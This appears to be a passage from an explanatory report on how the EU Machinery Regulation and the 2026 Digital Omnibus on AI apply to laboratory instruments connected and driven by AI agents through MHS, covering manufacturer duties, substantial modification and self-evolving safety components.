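The Regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exclusion would probably cover a rig that a physics group builds for one experiment and then takes apart. It wouldn't cover a standard robotic arm, even in a research laboratory, because the arm's maker designed it for general use. It also wouldn't cover a liquid handler sold for permanent installation.

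A laboratory that links standard machines, such as an arm, a liquid handler and a centrifuge, through MHS could become the manufacturer of a new machine under the Regulation, with a duty to assess its risks as a whole. This may be a bigger problem for such laboratories than the one The Next Web raises. The Regulation defines machinery to include a group of machines arranged and controlled so that they "function as an integral whole", and it defines a manufacturer to include anyone who makes machinery for their own use.

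Whether instruments connected through MHS count as one machine under European law depends on how closely they work together. Three instruments that share a temperature reading are probably still separate machines, but a robot arm that loads and starts a centrifuge, with nobody checking in between, looks much more like a single machine. Engineers already face this question when they build automated production lines, but MHS would raise it for people who have never dealt with machinery law. If MHS cuts integration to a few hours, the safety assessment could take longer than connecting the instruments.

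Adding MHS to a single machine is less likely to create new duties. The Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An agent that moves an arm within its existing fenced area would probably not meet this test. The change would probably qualify if the agent's new task made the arm reach across a walkway and the laboratory had to wire a light barrier into the arm's safety controls.

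### Fixed and learned limits

For most machinery, the manufacturer can assess its own product. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that an outside organisation must assess. One covers components that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Next Web mentions this stricter procedure right after its speed limit example, but an ordinary speed limit doesn't use machine learning.

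The Regulation has no technical definition of self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, says the term covers far more than many technologists might assume. The main uncertainty is whether it covers models that developers train once and then leave unchanged. "Evolving" suggests the behaviour must change after installation, but "using machine learning approaches" could include any trained model.

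| How the driver gets its speed limit | Self-evolving? |
|---|---|
| An engineer enters 250 mm/s | No |
| Claude suggests 250 mm/s from a tag, and an engineer checks and enters it | Probably not, because the limit stays fixed |
| A trained model slows the arm when it recognises a person on camera | Unclear if the model never changes after installation |
| The camera model also keeps learning from new recordings | Yes |

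The camera models warrant stricter treatment because they are harder to test than a fixed limit. An inspector can test a fixed speed limit by requesting 251 millimetres a second and checking that the driver refuses. A camera model might recognise a standing person every time but miss someone crouching behind a bench. If the model also keeps learning after it is tested, the results may no longer be accurate months later.

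An agent that uses machine learning to choose an arm's movements falls into this category only if it also performs the safety function itself. MHS keeps the model separate from the code that enforces the limits, which makes the driver more reliable and should also simplify approval. A driver that relied on Claude to decide whether each movement was safe would lose both advantages.

### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

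The rules changed again in July 2026, when the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It amends the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Before the change, a machine with a learned safety function could have faced the high-risk requirements of both laws.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid such overlaps. They moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the high-risk rules apply alongside product law, to Section B, where product law is primary. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* concludes that how machinery is treated now depends mainly on whether its safety system is self-evolving.

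The Omnibus therefore removes a second assessment but leaves the one under the Machinery Regulation in place. Companies may have to prepare for it without detailed standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the final vote, advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until the EU publishes harmonised ones, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

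The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, user assistance or better performance do not qualify. An agent that runs a dilution series or finds a misplaced rack would normally fall outside the definition.

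This narrower definition still matters for some laboratory equipment, because the EU's law on diagnostic devices remains in Section A. QIAGEN sells its new purification machine for clinical use. An agent that only helped an operator clear a fault would probably count as user assistance, but one meant to stop a run before it endangered a patient's result might count as a safety component. Even if the AI Act's high-risk rules didn't apply, QIAGEN would have to show that the machine, with the agent connected, met the rules for diagnostic devices.
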